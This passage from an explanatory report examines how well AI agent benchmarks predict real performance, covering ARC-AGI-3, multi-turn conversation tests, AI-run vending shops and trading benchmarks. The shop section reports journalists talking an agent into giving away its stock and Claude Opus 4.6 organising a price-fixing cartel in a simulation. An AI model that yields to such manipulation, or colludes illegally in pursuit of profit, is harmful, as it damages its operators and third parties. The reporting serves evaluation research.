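The actual difference is smaller. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, in which the horizon for four successes was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Agents therefore repeat their successes more often than they would if their failure rate were constant. The risk of failure may rise during a task, or the time a task takes humans may be a poor measure of how difficult it is for agents. Computing faults shared across runs could also produce the pattern. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

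### Success on every attempt

An agent with a 50% success rate might always complete the same half of its tasks, in which case a company could learn which tasks to give it. If the agent instead had an even chance on each task, the company would have to check everything it did.

Actual agents fall in between. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with that last group.

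Some benchmarks now require success on every attempt. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks using 121 sets of online tools, and counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all three attempts. Scores ranged from 7% to 51%. The strongest models would have scored 7 or 8 points higher if one attempt had been enough.

That drop is much smaller than independent errors would cause. An agent with a 59% chance of passing each task would pass only about 20% of them three times in a row. The strongest agents mostly passed and failed the same tasks each time, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests.

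The success rate across all models fell from 39% on tasks that needed one or two tools in sequence to 13% on those that needed five or more. Errors that accumulate from step to step would produce this pattern, but longer tasks may also involve harder decisions. The benchmark also penalises some kinds of recovery. To give every model the same conditions, it replays recorded tool responses, so an agent that tries something the original run never did gets an error message. People who checked one model's results agreed with about 95% of the automatic passes but only 74% of all automatic verdicts, so some of the recorded failures were probably successes.

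Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues examined whether agents have become more dependable as their accuracy has improved (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from GAIA, which tests web research and work with files, and from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

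Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier in τ-bench, where the agent has a limited set of actions, than on the open web. Rewording a request still caused large drops in several models' GAIA scores.

The comparison depends partly on the definition of reliability. If an agent succeeds in a proportion *p* of its runs on a task, its consistency score is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five of its runs scores 1, but so does one that fails all five. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent that improves from no successes to four out of five is far more useful, but its consistency score falls by almost two-thirds. This may be one reason why smaller models were often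 as consistent as larger ones.

The overall score also goes down when an agent reaches the same correct result by a different route or at a different cost. An auditor might object to this variation, but many users wouldn't. Slow growth in the overall score therefore doesn't show that agents have improved just as slowly at completing tasks consistently. The share of tasks that an agent completes on every run would measure that more directly.

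How much consistency matters also depends on whether someone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a coding assistant can be useful even if it sometimes fails, because a programmer reviews its suggestions. When an agent issues refunds without review, each mistake causes a real loss.

### Small gains and repaired mistakes

Compounding also magnifies improvements. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a test score but makes the agent's 50% horizon ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that progress can appear to slow on short tests while the length of task that models can complete is still growing exponentially.

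They also measured how many additions reasoning models could do in a single turn while still getting the right total at least 80% of the time. The last column shows the accuracy per addition that would produce each result if errors were independent.

| Model | Additions | Implied accuracy per addition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
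| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 could do 18 times as many additions as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the implied difference in accuracy per addition is less than 0.2 percentage points. On a test of single additions, all four models would score close to 100%. But the task is artificial, since a short program could do the sum and every step is the same known kind. Sinha and colleagues say that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

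Repairing mistakes can improve an agent's chance of finishing a long task as much as avoiding them. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the agent's chance of finishing a 500-step task rises from 0.7% to 61%. This works only if the agent can undo the mistake. It can restore an earlier version of a file, but it can't easily take back a confidential email once it's sent.

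People may have an advantage on long tasks partly because they are better at correcting their earlier mistakes. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, their success would have fallen to about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested error correction as a possible explanation, but noted that a mixture of more and less able people would produce the same pattern even if none of them corrected anything.

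AI agents already recover well from some errors. When Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random with 20% probability, most models completed nearly as many tasks as before. But these faults usually come with an error message or a missing response, while a wrong assumption may produce no warning, so the agent has to notice the mistake itself before it can fix it. On GAIA, recent models estimated their overall success rate more accurately than older ones, but they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed, and some were worse.

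## Learning unknown rules by acting: the ARC-AGI tests

When a model adds up a long list of numbers, the requirements of each step are clear from the start. In an unfamiliar setting, an agent first has to find out what its actions do and what counts as success. The ARC-AGI tests come closest to a controlled comparison of these situations, because the same organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, moved from static puzzles with worked examples to games with no instructions.

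### A puzzle and a game

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. In an invented example, each of three input grids contains a blue shape and one red cell, and each output grid shows the shape moved until it touches the red cell. The solver gets a fourth input and has to draw the output. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require more reasoning steps, so the shape might also change colour depending on how many holes it has. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newer test, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. In both sets, the solver can see all the evidence from the start.

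ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move and, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers used no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so prior knowledge helps only with basics such as how objects move and collide. The games are interactive but not dynamic, because the screen changes only when the player acts.

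In one game, cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner of the screen. Players have to work this out by pressing keys, noticing that one turns the container and another applies paint, and guessing that the pattern is the target. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished all six levels.

### The human testers and the score

ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 participants, who had one attempt at each game and earned an extra $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried most games, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people completed every level. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a similar rule for ARC-AGI-2, where at least two testers solved each puzzle.

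ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The selection rule can also accept games that most people can't solve. If each tester had a 20% chance of finishing a game, there would be a 62% chance that at least two out of ten would finish it.

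momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a forum post, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the makers chose their measures to get a striking result. The criticism of the 100% figure is fair, but the models really were far behind ordinary people. From the game logs, OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% under official conditions.

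The score depends on action efficiency, or how many moves an agent needs compared with a person playing for the first time:

level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the agent's number of actions, and h is the median number among the people who completed that level. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. Later levels have more weight. An agent that uses fewer actions than the human median gets a little extra credit, up to a cap. The table shows a made-up game with five levels.

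| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | Not completed | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not reached | 0% |

The game score is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) / 15, or 15%, although the agent completed three of the five levels. An agent that finished every level of every game in twice as many actions as humans would score only 25%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise agents that try moves at random until something works.

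Unlike a score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, a score of 7.8% on the games is therefore not the percentage of tasks that a model solved. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out at the launch that the two scales are not comparable. But harsh scoring explains only part of the difference, because models also completed few games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that this model completed five public games that no model had beaten before, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* puts the new total at six. So before late July 2026, models under official conditions had completed only one of the 25.

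### Six months of scores

When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. That figure was recalculated after ARC Prize switched from comparing models with the second-best human player on each level to comparing them with the median player. In June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 1.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 7.8% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 with 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra with 62.7% in September.

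These scores are not perfectly comparable. In June, ARC Prize reworded its standard prompt to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next, and it didn't retest the six earlier models because of the cost. The new prompt may account for part of the rise after March, but it can't explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, because both scores came after the change.

Sol's 92.5% on the puzzles would have been a very poor predictor of its performance on the games. But the two tests differed in age as well as format. ARC-AGI-2 had been public for 16 months when Sol took it, and ARC-AGI-3 for less than four. The best commercial model ARC Prize had verified on ARC-AGI-2 by December 2025, about nine months after its release, scored 37.6%. Some of the gap between Sol's two scores may therefore reflect how long developers had been working on each kind of problem.

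### How models misread the games

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what went wrong in 160 runs by two models that scored below 1%. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out how it helped reach the goal. In cd82, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never combined the two into a plan to reproduce the pattern in the corner, and scored zero.

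Models also mistook the games for games from their training data. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its moves testing that idea.

Early success sometimes made things worse. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this error. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

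A static puzzle gives some protection against this kind of mistake because its examples are all correct and a solver can check a proposed rule against all of them before answering. In a game, a player's theory also determines which evidence it collects, so a player with the wrong theory may never make the move that would disprove it. Good puzzle scores therefore show that a model can find a rule in well-chosen evidence, but they are little evidence of whether it can gather that evidence itself.

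### What a model may remember between moves

The official harness also contributed to the low scores by deleting Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had access to its recent moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not to the plans behind them.

OpenAI's two changes, keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves, raised Sol's score on the public games to 38.3% while cutting the text it produced to about a sixth, so the gain didn't come from longer thinking. Before the changes, much of Sol's effort went into working out the same game again at every move.

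ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features from the model's developer to preserve the model's reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on the semi-private games, a set of 55 that it keeps unpublished for testing commercial models.

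| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The last row suggests that private reasoning is only part of the explanation. With reasoning effort set to none, the model presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, yet the second harness still raised its score by more than 60 points. Most of that gain probably came from better handling of the long record of moves. Under the Standard harness, the model also scored higher with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning writes more in its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

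ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it gives every model the same simple interface, so scores are comparable across developers. ARC Prize also says the harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and it believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

This reflects a worry that harnesses can contain the answer. ARC Prize built one that replays human moves and scores 100% on the public games without any intelligence. More ordinary harnesses can also include their designers' understanding of a game. A team at Duke University built one while working with three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the others. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, tr87, but stayed at 0% on another, bp35. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that such harnesses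 don't carry over to unseen games. But tr87 wasn't one of the three games the team had worked with, so the harness seems to have helped with some new games and not others.

OpenAI replies that its two settings are not specific to these games. It uses them in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex, and trains its models to rely on them. The comparison with people also supports this view, since the human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next.

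François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, largely accepted the argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but considers it fair to use general settings available to any customer. He concedes that using different settings makes models harder to compare, but finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are published.

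A drawback of the second harness is that ARC Prize can't read the reasoning it preserves. The study of failed runs depended on reading the models' reasoning at each move, and such studies become harder when more of that reasoning is hidden.

The higher score is the better guide to how Astra will perform in a product that keeps its reasoning, while the lower score is better for comparing Astra with earlier models tested in the same way. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. Even the Standard harness isn't neutral, because it favours models that happen to write good visible notes.

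The two sets of results show roughly how much of Sol's shortfall came from the harness and how much from the model. Restoring Sol's memory almost tripled its score on the public games, so the harness caused a substantial part of the shortfall. With its memory restored, Sol still scored 10 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, and it was much further from matching the median successful player on every level. The model itself accounted for this remaining gap, which Astra closed two months later.

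### Puzzle scores as a guide to the order

Leading models have since scored even closer to the maximum. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026. Its November scores are 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The list doesn't include the harness used for each score, but it shows 99.95% for GPT-6 Astra's release, so the recent scores probably also come from the Provider Adapter.

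Across the 19 listed releases since July with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, the rank correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.89. Results on the puzzles therefore predicted very well how models ranked on the games, but not how high they scored. The change of harness may have exaggerated the correlation, since the newest and strongest models probably had the better memory.

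The prediction is much less reliable among models with similar puzzle scores. These are the six releases that scored between 80% and 93% on ARC-AGI-2:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.78% |

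The rank correlation in this group is only about 0.2. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, and the harnesses probably differ, but the table shows that a particular model's puzzle score can be a poor guide to its game score. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, four months after Sol, solved more than four-fifths of the puzzles but scored under 3% on the games. The gap has closed for the strongest models but remains wide for some others.

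### Learning in context and learning that lasts

A model's parameters stay the same while it plays. Before each move, the harness sends it a text containing the current screen and whatever the harness has kept from earlier moves, and the model produces its next move from that text. If the text includes a note that a certain key turns the container, the model will produce a different move than it would without the note. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's behaviour improves with experience, but everything it has learned during the game is in the text.

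This is why the treatment of old messages matters so much. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the official harness's limit of 175,000 characters left room for at most 42 screens. A person needs about 50 actions for the sixth level of the game vc33 alone. Before finishing that level, a model could lose access to its opening moves and anything it had learned from them but not written down.

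Good notes take up far less room than screens. Astra recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its unfinished plans in its own shorthand, which described an ordered sequence of moves in a few words. Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after the models began to win.

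An agent can also store what it learns as a program. In a separate trial with coding tools, Astra played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against the screen. The human testers didn't have these tools, so this trial doesn't show how Astra compares with people.

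A person who plays a hundred of these games will probably approach the next one differently, even a month later. A model starts each game with nothing learned from the earlier ones unless the harness saves notes for it to read or a developer trains it further.

The software company Agno tested saved notes in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*. Google's small Gemini Flash model scored 37.33% on the public games when it started with no notes, and 96.42% when it could read manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. This shows that written notes can transfer a lot of skill from one model to another. But the manuals covered the same games, so the result is more like a player succeeding with a walkthrough than a player getting better at new games.

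ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a few attempts at broader learning. One agent, which carries changes to its parameters from game to game, scored 63.1%. Another, which collects confirmed knowledge in a file, scored 43.9%. The agents' makers reported these scores themselves, from tests on public games that anyone can study in advance. The scores also don't show how much each agent gained from what it carried over. Measuring that would require running the same agent with its memory erased between games.

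The games are also short, with the median human attempt lasting 7.4 minutes. A new employee spends months learning which customers pay late and which of a colleague's estimates to trust, and may never write most of it down. An agent that kept notes for that long would have to find the relevant one among thousands and notice when an old one was no longer true. Neither problem arises in a short game whose rules never change, so even a perfect score is weak evidence that a model could learn a job over several weeks.

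### Practice, discovery and fixed rules

Scores may have risen rapidly because models became better at learning unknown rules in general, or because they had practised on similar games. ARC Prize believes that practice had already inflated scores on its puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check. ARC Prize cites as a sign of this a run in which Gemini 3 used the ARC puzzles' colour numbering, although the prompt never mentioned it. If ARC-AGI-2 scores were inflated, that inflation explains part of the gap between puzzle and game scores, and the gap is not all due to acting being harder than answering.

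ARC Prize tried to prevent this with ARC-AGI-3 by making the private games different from the public ones. It considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. Memorising the public games would therefore help little with the private ones, but training on thousands of invented games in the same format might still help a lot.

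There is some evidence of this for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder's report on its record score describes Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, but the results can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

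Some evidence points to broader ability. OpenAI mentions that Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But one user reported this single success, and the game is a sequel to one the model may have known well. This result doesn't show how much of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 will carry over to other unfamiliar settings.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, argue that even an efficient win doesn't show what a system has learned or whether it changed its mind for the right reason. The system may have revised the part of its theory that the evidence contradicted, or it may have kept guessing until something worked. They propose a more direct test, which is to change one thing at a time and observe how the system responds. In cd82, for example, a tester could recolour the objects, which shouldn't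 affect how a good player plays, and then swap the functions of two keys halfway through. A player that had learned to test its beliefs would notice the contradiction, drop the old rule about those keys and keep everything else it knew.

The official ARC-AGI games are deterministic and closed-ended, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so a player that has found a rule can rely on it until the end of the game. Every game also has a way to win, which at least two people have found. Outside the games, an agent may have to decide whether a surprising result means that its theory was wrong, that conditions have changed or that it was unlucky, and the task may have no solution.

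## Environments with users, customers, markets and opponents

The ARC-AGI-3 games have no other players, but most jobs involve customers, colleagues or rivals whose reactions become part of the task. What a customer writes next depends on how the agent answered the last message, so one poor reply can make the rest of the conversation harder. People leave out facts until asked. Some also deliberately look for an agent's weaknesses and keep exploiting the ones they find. Question-and-answer tests don't measure these effects, just as tests on recorded drives don't measure the results of a model's own steering.

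### People who ask for medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 participants that tested the same models alone and with people. According to *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which cites the trial, the models alone identified the medical condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants who used them identified it in fewer than 34.5%.

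A consultation succeeds only if the person mentions the symptoms that matter, the model names the right condition, and the person picks it out from the model's other suggestions. If the model named the right condition 95% of the time, and people got each of their two steps right 60% of the time, only 34% of consultations would end with the right answer. A moderate error rate at each step would therefore be enough to explain the result.

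The researchers read 30 of the real conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, while the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers (Nature Asia, 2026).

The 94.9% figure measures how accurate a model is once someone has collected the relevant facts. A doctor who types in a full case history is much closer to that situation than a worried parent is. The gap between the two figures shows how much accuracy is lost when people use the model, but it doesn't show whether the model helped them.

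Bean and colleagues also conclude that simulated conversations fail to predict these difficulties, which weakens the case for using them as a cheaper replacement for human trials. But a simulated user can give every model the same facts in the same way, so a tester can find out whether models have trouble with conversation even when the user does nothing wrong.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

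*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into small pieces. One school maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one detail per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting would give three hours, but the correct answer is five.

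They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with ten runs of each instruction. To check that the splitting hadn't lost any information, they also gave the models all the pieces at once as a list. These are GPT-4.1's scores out of 100:

| Task | Original request | All pieces in a list | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
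| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models, scores on the list version were 95% as high as on the original. Scores on the split version averaged 39% lower than on the original, and every model did worse on every task.

The models' ranking changed much less than their scores. For the five tasks that all 15 models took, the rank correlation between the original and split versions is about 0.90, calculated from the published averages. Someone who chose a model using the ordinary benchmark would have chosen well but greatly overestimated how often it would succeed in conversation.

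Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran each model ten times on each instruction. They used the 90th percentile score to measure its best work, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles to measure its inconsistency. In the split version, the 90th percentile score was only 16% lower, but the gap more than doubled, to about 50 points. The strongest models were about as inconsistent as the weakest.

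The models tended to answer too early, guess at missing details and then rely on their own wrong answers. In one trial, the user repeated every detail in a final message. This raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 90.9 it scored when given the details as a list with no earlier conversation. Since the final message contained everything the model needed, the remaining gap probably came from the earlier exchange, including the model's own mistakes.

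The simulated user was unusually cooperative. It never changed its mind and kept supplying details until none were left. The scoring was also lenient, since a correct answer at any point counted as a success. But the user was harder to deal with than most people in one way, because it sent every detail in a separate message. In a smaller trial with two models, however, splitting a request into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

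The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban and his team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average drop in accuracy was 33%, down from 39% for earlier models. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Laban suspects that losses with real users could be greater, especially when people change their minds.

### Simulated and real shops

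A shop's customers don't necessarily want the agent running it to succeed. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. Each sub-task is simple, but the agents often did worse as the run went on. Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, has since run real shops, some with Anthropic.

| Setting | People or programs the agent dealt with | Result |
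|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2, 2026 | Simulated suppliers, some dishonest | The best model turned $500 into about $8,000 |
| Anthropic's office, early 2025 | Employees who bargained for fun | Lost money |
| Anthropic's offices, late 2025 | The same, plus AI colleagues | Few loss-making weeks |
| *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, late 2025 | Nearly 70 journalists | Lost more than $1,000 |
| Andon Market, San Francisco, 2026 | The public and hired staff | Still losing money in September |

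In the first real shop, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 choose the stock, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, while people restocked the shelves. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

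Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop's loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, with better search, customer records and a display of what each item had cost. But Anthropic had changed the model, instructions and tools together, and its employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so the shop's improvement doesn't measure how much the model improved.

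Employees could still talk the agent into bad decisions. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until someone told it that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, the agent tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

The newsroom test comes closest to isolating the effect of customers. According to Globes' *This is what happened when an AI agent was put in charge of the office snack machine*, an agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed its rules strictly while only a handful of employees could write to it. Then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. One of them persuaded the agent, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and the agent announced a giveaway. Within days, it had given away almost all its stock, including a PlayStation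 5.

The number of customers matters because once one finds a trick that works, the others can copy it. If each of 70 journalists had only a 5% chance of finding a way to get free goods, there would be a 97% chance that at least one would succeed. A test with five polite customers would probably miss the weakness.

Andon Market, which opened in April 2026, is a much larger business. Andon Labs gave its agent, Luna, $100,000 and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders doubted Luna's claim that it could make a profit within three months. bzh.life's *A shop run by artificial intelligence has opened in San Francisco*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the shop lost about $13,000 early on and that Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle.

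The losses continued. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but forgot it until someone reminded it. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a reporter who visited in September found no customers.

A human manager might have lost money there too. Nobody has run a comparable shop with the same rent, location and budget, so the losses don't show how far Luna falls short of a person.

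Simulated profits are also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *AutoVend* (2026), an agent manages 20 vending machines supplied from one warehouse and pays for every restocking visit. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a program that followed fixed stock-control rules. Without such a baseline, a balance of $8,000 in Vending-Bench 2 could reflect good management or an easy market.

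Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Andon Labs used its experience with real vending machines to make the simulation harder. Suppliers now try to overcharge, deliveries arrive late, and trusted suppliers go out of business. GPT-5.1 paid one supplier that had already closed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and Gemini 3 Pro finished well behind with just under $5,500. None of these additions simulates customers who argue for hours to get free stock.

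Profit is also an incomplete score. In a version with competing machines, Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel and sent rivals to expensive suppliers. The cartel helped it charge more for water, but a real company could face prosecution for the same conduct. Newer Claude models ran a business better than older ones in both the simulation and the real shops. However, the simulation and the shops used different models, products and customers, so a simulated balance can't be used to forecast a real shop's results.

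### Live trading

Markets seem to offer an ideal test because nobody can leak tomorrow's prices. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models manage simulated portfolios at live prices for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. The models chose among 15 US stocks and cash, and separately among bets on Polymarket, where people bet on future events such as a recession.

Yu and colleagues compared the models' returns with their scores on LMArena, a leaderboard based on which chatbot replies people prefer. The rank correlation was 0.054 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket. They conclude that high general ability doesn't imply good trading. But with 21 models, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly −0.4 to 0.5 for stocks and −0.7 to 0.1 for Polymarket.

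These intervals don't account for luck within each run, which is another source of error. In LiveTradeBench, the best model gained 6.25% on stocks and the worst 1.78%, a gap of about 4.5 points. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran the same model more than once, changing only the random seed, and two such runs ended 5.2 points apart on average. Wang's tests replayed three past markets, including a crash, so returns may have varied more than they did in autumn 2025. But if luck had even half that effect in LiveTradeBench, much of the ranking for stocks was noise.

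A longer trial would identify the better trading model more reliably, but the improvement would be slow. Suppose one model's expected return is 5 percentage points a year higher than another's, and the difference between their yearly returns has a standard deviation of 10 points. After 50 trading days, the better model would have about a 59% chance of being ahead. That chance would take almost 11 years to reach 95%, and both models would be obsolete long before then.

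Results in one market also failed to carry over to the other. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on stocks but lost 34% on Polymarket, where only four of the 21 models made money. Yu and colleagues found some sign that the models were responding to events. Recalculating returns as if each model had acted several days late lowered Polymarket returns by about 2 points, but a two-day delay barely changed stock returns.

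Wang's agents bought the stocks with the most positive news, but they earned just as much when Wang removed the headlines. The paper's title contrasts beta, the return from exposure to the market as a whole, with alpha, the part that might reflect skill. An agent that keeps most of its money in stocks will beat a cautious one in a rally and lose to it in a crash, even if neither can pick stocks. The agents did follow instructions. One rule about holding cash reduced the share of money a GPT-based agent kept in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, with a reduction in all six pairs of runs.

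Trading results may depend more on the software around the model than on the model itself. *When Agents Trade* (2025) tested four agent designs with several underlying models in live stock and cryptocurrency markets, and found that the design explained more of the variation in outcomes than the model did. If so, a ranking of models would be a poor guide to returns, even over a long period.

Prices already reflect much of what other traders know, so even a very capable model may have no advantage to exploit. A weak correlation between benchmark scores and returns is therefore weak evidence on whether benchmarks predict competence in general. Some researchers now score the trading process instead of the returns. *LiveMACE* (2026) ran five models in live paper trading for about 30 days in spring 2026 and rated how well they used tools, used memory, followed rules and collaborated. A different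 model came first on each. GPT-5.4 was best with tools (0.894 out of 1) and worst at collaboration (0.265), so even these steadier measures don't identify a single best model.

### Opponents at Go

An opponent in a game may study an agent closely, whereas most traders in a market don't know or care how it works. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays Go far better than the best people. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it before KataGo responds.

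The attack worked even when KataGo searched through ten million steps before each move. One of the researchers learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs convincingly without a computer's help.

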